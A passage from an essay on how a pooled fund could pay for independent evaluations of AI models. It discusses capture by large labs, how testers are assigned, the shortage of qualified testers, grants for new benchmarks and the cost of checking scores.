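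| Who checks the tester | Accreditation bodies, in the long run | A public oversight body, with money for repeat tests | No agreed standard |
| Who may publish | Not specified | The public receives a summary | No agreed standard |

Anthropic deserves some credit for saying openly that its arrangement isn't ideal. But $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, at least four times the largest yearly contribution that Koivula and Tlaie had in mind. Not all of that money will pay for evaluations of Anthropic's models, but a company with such a budget could offer part of it to a pooled fund and invite its competitors to match the contribution.

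### Would the largest labs control the fund?

Contributions based on spending would come mostly from a few companies. Suppose two labs spend $100 billion each on AI and three spend $19 billion each. If each contributed 0.05% of its spending, the fund would receive $128.5 million, 78% of it from the two larger labs. If either of those two left, the fund would lose 39% of its income. In a voluntary scheme, the fund's manager would be aware of that risk even if neither lab threatened to leave.

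If the fee is compulsory, companies can't threaten to stop paying. Having them pay several years ahead would also help, but if payment is voluntary, this only postpones the problem. For example, Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms. Meta can't take that money back, but *Key Institutional Considerations* points out that the board still depends on the company for further payments.

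Labs could also influence the fund through the interests they share. Unlimited private testing suits every large lab, so a fund run by large labs would be unlikely to restrict it. Keeping company representatives off the governing body would help, as would giving seats to hospitals, smaller developers and others who rely on the scores. The fund would still need technical advice from the labs, and many experts outside the labs will have worked for one.

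### Speed and the shortage of testers

A public body that invites bids, reviews plans and hears objections could easily take months to appoint a tester, and AI models improve too quickly for such a delay. A fund that gave grants once a year might pay for a benchmark that models had nearly solved before its first results came out.

Assigning testers can be quick. Gujarat's software can assign auditors automatically because the regulator has certified them beforehand. An AI fund could keep a similar list of approved testers and agree on standard prices in advance. The fund would still need labs to provide unreleased models promptly, and labs could refuse unless a law required them to.

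The list of testers might be very short. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more volunteered than the researchers could use, but the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. If only three qualified testers had no conflict with a particular lab, each would test that lab about one time in three. They would have little to gain from pleasing the lab, since it couldn't choose its tester, but their staff might still hope for jobs there.

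Random assignment can also send the wrong expert, since someone who is good at testing coding agents may know nothing about medicine. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes matching testers to the work by skill, which is sensible but gives the committee more discretion than a random draw. Frequent rotation also means that new testers have to keep learning how a lab's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this takes a lot of effort.

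### Paying for new benchmarks

Most of these schemes were designed for audits, in which the tester applies an existing standard. A benchmark builder has to decide what to measure and invent a way to measure it. A fund could not sensibly pick a team at random to invent a medical benchmark, and an engineer could not check the benchmark's accuracy by repeating the invention two weeks later.

The Health Effects Institute is a better model for this part of the work. A fund could invite proposals, have one committee choose among them, and have another review the finished benchmarks. *Key Institutional Considerations* similarly includes open grants for reusable methods and new testers, and keeps them separate from decisions about who gets testing contracts.

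Running the finished benchmark is much more like an audit, and Gujarat's method fits it well. In the illustrative budget, testing models costs $200,000 a year. Having another team repeat a random fifth of the runs would cost $40,000. Asking new experts to solve a random fifth of the 300 questions, at four hours each and $100 an hour, would cost another $24,000. The fund could therefore check both the scores and the answer key for $64,000. Scores vary between runs, so the fund would have to allow for that variation before it penalised anyone.

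A fund also needs to be careful about how it pays for questions. *Key Institutional Considerations* would forbid paying testers more for finding more failures. Epoch AI's reward for problems that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve raises a similar issue. It could make a test slightly harder for that model and closely related ones than for competitors' models. A fund could ask builders to screen questions with models from several labs.

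A single fund would also let one committee choose which topics get benchmarks. If the committee thought medical benchmarks were dull, the university group would have nowhere else to apply. The committee might also prefer safe proposals from well-known teams. A cautious committee could easily have rejected First Proof's unusual idea of using unpublished results. Donors and governments should therefore keep paying for some benchmarks separately, even if a pooled fund is well funded.
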